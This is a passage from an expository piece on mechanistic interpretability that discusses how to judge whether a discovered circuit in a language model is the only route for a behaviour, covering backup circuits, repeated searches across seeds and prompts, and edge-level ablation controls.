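This is strong evidence that the top 20 edges matter. The other sets came from edges ranked 21 to 200, so they are a much harder comparison than random edges from the whole model. With the entire circuit removed instead of 20 edges, the best new circuit scored below 0.001.

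The failed search for a backup is weaker evidence than it seems. The first and last columns are almost the same because the new search could use only the edges left after the first cut. If all the edges left in Gemma together score 0.056, a search among them has little chance of finding a good circuit.

The cause may be a bottleneck at the first MLP block. The connection from the input to that block was among the most important in all four models, and most later components depend on its output. Cutting this connection would corrupt both the main circuit and any backup downstream. Punzo and colleagues rule out a compact backup under their method, but acknowledge that a larger, more spread-out one could exist.

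They also repeated the search on three samples of prompts, and the circuits had 80% to 100% of their edges in common. This is far more agreement than DiscoGP showed, but the comparison mainly tests whether one method gives a stable answer. EAP-IG ranks edges by their average score and doesn't look for an alternative circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found that gradient scores vary greatly from one input to another. An average over 500 prompts can still be stable, so agreement between samples doesn't mean that the same edges matter on every prompt.

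The animacy circuits also depend on how the researchers define the task. When they changed the possible answers to names of people and things, a new search found circuits that shared only about 40% to 70% of their edges with the originals. When they also changed the sentences, the original circuit in GPT-2 small was correct 5% of the time, while the full model was still correct 86% of the time.

The results of the animacy study and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, forbidding a few edges prevented the search from finding a good circuit for the full task, and the connection from the input to the first MLP block was prominent. Models may have a few connections near the input that any circuit needs, followed by many interchangeable ones. If so, whether a route looks unique depends partly on which part of it the researcher examines.

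### Looking for a second route

The evidence that many different circuits can account for the same behavior comes mostly from experiments that keep a set of edges and disable the rest. A large effect from cutting a single edge in an otherwise intact model is less vulnerable to this ambiguity, because no other route made up for the loss in that run. But cutting another edge earlier or later in the same chain could have an equally large effect, so the edge found may not be the only important one.

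A claim based on a search needs more than one run of that search. Between runs, the researcher can change the random seed, the sample of prompts and, with ACDC, the order of the heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. This can take a lot of compute. Their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, or about ten hours each. Repeating the search takes far less compute when the list of candidates is short, like the 32 attention edges in D8.

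Edges that recur in most runs form a reasonable candidate route, which the researcher then has to test as a whole, on new prompts and at edge level. Treating the less frequent edges as noise could hide the redundancy that makes single-edge tests fail. If edge 1 appears mainly in runs where edge 2 is missing, the two may be substitutes, and the researcher can test this by cutting both in the intact model.

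Comparing the route with random sets of the same number of edges shows that it is better than an arbitrary choice, but the comparison rarely finds the best alternative. In D8, the random sets happened to include at least one that beat the frozen route. A random sample of four-edge sets from all the edges of GPT-2 small would almost certainly miss a good alternative.

To test whether the route is unique, the researcher has to search for an alternative, either penalising or forbidding the edges of the first route. If nothing works with all of those edges forbidden, the researcher should allow them again one at a time, because several alternatives may share one necessary edge with the first route. Any alternative has to pass the same controls as the original, including a cut in the intact model, to rule out subnetworks that work only in isolation.

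Shih and colleagues didn't search their D8 model for other routes. Their evidence supports the claim that a route through four attention edges accounts for about two thirds of CUS, but not that it is the only route. The stronger claim would require a search that found no alternatives, and a statement of which edges that search covered.
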